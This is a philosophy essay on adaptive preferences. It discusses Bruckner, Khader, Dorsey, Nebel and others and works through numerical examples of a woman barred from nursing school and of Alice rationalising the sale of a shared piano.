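A woman who stays with a violent husband need not be confused. Leaving may be dangerous or may mean losing her children, and accepting her situation for now can be a sensible response to bad alternatives. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of what ordinary people think about such a case, found that they often regarded the woman's attitudes as rational, free and true to who she was, though that doesn't prove they were right.

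### Is adaptation itself the problem?

Bruckner thinks it is rational to act on many adaptive preferences. His test is whether the person would endorse the preference if they thought about it, which matters more than how they acquired it.

Breakey mostly agrees, and adds that people would usually endorse a preference that makes them happier, as long as they weren't mistaken about their opportunities. His example of such a mistake comes from the Stoic Epictetus, who described girls noticing from the age of fourteen that men value them only for the pleasure they give, and so putting all their hopes in their appearance. They have adapted to what seems to be their best chance of happiness, but they don't know what other chances they have, or how briefly this one will last.

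A harder case for Bruckner is the woman who suppresses her dislike of washing the dishes. If she thought about her new willingness, she would probably approve of it, because she judges it by the ideal of obedience that produced it. Bruckner could reply that she then has a reason to act on this willingness, but her approval is not evidence that her upbringing was good for her.

The philosopher Serene Khader defines adaptive preferences more narrowly, as preferences that are incompatible with a person's basic welfare and that oppression helped to cause. One sign that oppression helped to cause a preference is that it would disappear if the person's conditions improved or they learned more about the facts. A woman who doesn't want enough to eat might have an adaptive preference in this sense. The student bound for WashU does not, because going there doesn't threaten his welfare. Khader also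 warns against assuming that women with adaptive preferences see themselves as worthless. They often compare themselves with their peers in ways that show a clear sense of their own worth.

Dorsey has explained the trouble with adaptive preferences in two ways. In 2010 he discussed Erin, who spent years trying to become a dancer, kept failing, and trained herself to prefer being a painter. He argued that this didn't make being a great painter better for her than being a great dancer, because which life is better for someone can't depend on which is more likely.

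Nebel, in *Status Quo Bias* (2015), replies that being the status quo can sometimes make an option better. For example, using the metric system might be worse for the United States than keeping its customary units, but only because it already uses them and switching would be disruptive. Nebel thinks there is a simpler explanation of what is wrong when a woman prefers to be dominated, which is that being dominated is bad for her, so she has reason not to want it, however she came to want it.

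By 2017 Dorsey had also come to argue that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, it can't be because they are adaptive. Suppose two women prefer a life in which their husbands make every decision. One has never had an alternative, and the other gave up a successful career for it. If this life is bad for the first woman because she has no say in it, it seems bad for the second for the same reason.

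This seems right about what makes their lives bad, but the women's histories still affect what other people can learn from their preferences. The woman who gave up a career has at least compared two ways of living, whereas the other might have said she was content with whatever she was given.

### The tailor who wanted to be a nurse

These disagreements are easier to sort out if we ask separately whether it is rational for a person to value her situation more highly, whether the situation is good, and whether other people may cite her new attitude as a reason to leave things as they are.

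Suppose a woman of forty always wanted to be a nurse. The only secondary school in her town does not admit girls, so she left school at twelve and became a tailor, and it is now too late for her to train as a nurse. Her life scores 4 for enjoyment while she still longs to be a nurse. It would score 7 if she came to like tailoring, minus 1 for the effort of doing so. If she had become a nurse, it would have scored 9.

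It is rational for her to try to like tailoring, because 6 is more than 4. The school's rule was unfair, but that doesn't affect this comparison, since she can no longer escape the rule's effects.

Her situation still isn't good. Even after making the best of it, she is 3 points worse off than she would have been as a nurse. Liking tailoring even more wouldn't be enough either, because even if her enjoyment of her life rose to 10, the town would still have denied her an education because she was a girl. As Nebel points out, the fact that it would be good for us to have a preference doesn't show that what we prefer is good.

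The town council may not cite her contentment as a reason to keep the rule, because the rule helped produce it, just as being unable to reach the grapes helped produce the fox's low opinion of them. Her contentment is also poor evidence about what girls would gain from going to school. Suppose a survey finds that 80 per cent of women her age are content with their work. If most people settle into whatever work they have, the figure might have been the same whether or not these women would have been happier as nurses, so the council could learn nothing from it about the benefits of admitting girls. The council would learn more from what girls choose in a town where the school admits them.

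The council should still take her preference seriously when the decision concerns her own life. If it offered her a late place on a nursing course and she would now rather keep her shop, nobody should force her to go. Breakey thinks adaptive preferences are good reasons for respecting what a person consents to, but not for deciding which opportunities other people get. In one of his examples, Amy's parents coerced her into practising tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. She now loves the game, and taking it away would harm her, but this doesn't excuse her parents.

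Her contentment could also affect other people. The rule is settled as far as her own career is concerned, but the town could still change it. Suppose that if she became content she would stop campaigning against the rule, and that this would lower the chance of changing it by one in a thousand. For her own sake, she loses nothing. But if a change would eventually let 1,000 girls have lives worth 9 instead of the 6 they could get by making the best of tailoring, the expected loss to them is

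$$0.001 \times 1{,}000 \times 3 = 3$$

This is more than the 2 points she gains. Revaluing could therefore be rational for her and still do more harm than good overall.

She can avoid this by coming to like tailoring without thinking any better of the rule. Breakey makes a similar point about a woman who decides, in a society that makes it hard for women to work, that she would rather not have a job. Her preference may be rational. But if she concludes that working is wrong for all women, including her daughters, she is reasoning like the fox.

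### Alice and the piano

A person can also try to feel better about harm they have done to someone else. One of Dorst's readers objected that this is what people usually have in mind when they criticise rationalisation. Alice's excuse for selling the piano she shared with Bob is an example. Dorst agreed that he should leave such cases out and defend only the rationalisation of one's own preferences. He added that something can be rational without being moral.

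He needs to leave them out because his premises could otherwise fit Alice quite well. Suppose guilt is making her life worse by 3. If she could talk herself into approving of the sale with an effort of 1, she would gain 2 overall. That calculation doesn't include Bob's loss of his piano.

It also treats the whole matter as settled, although Alice can still apologise, give Bob his half of the money or try to buy the piano back, and her guilt may prompt her to do so. Lying to him about why she sold it also makes it harder for him to predict what she will do next. If she comes to believe her own excuse, she may sell his bicycle too.

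Bob can reasonably revalue his own situation. If the piano is never coming back, he might as well enjoy having more space in the living room. But Alice can't point to his good mood as evidence that she was right to sell it, and she still owes him half the money.
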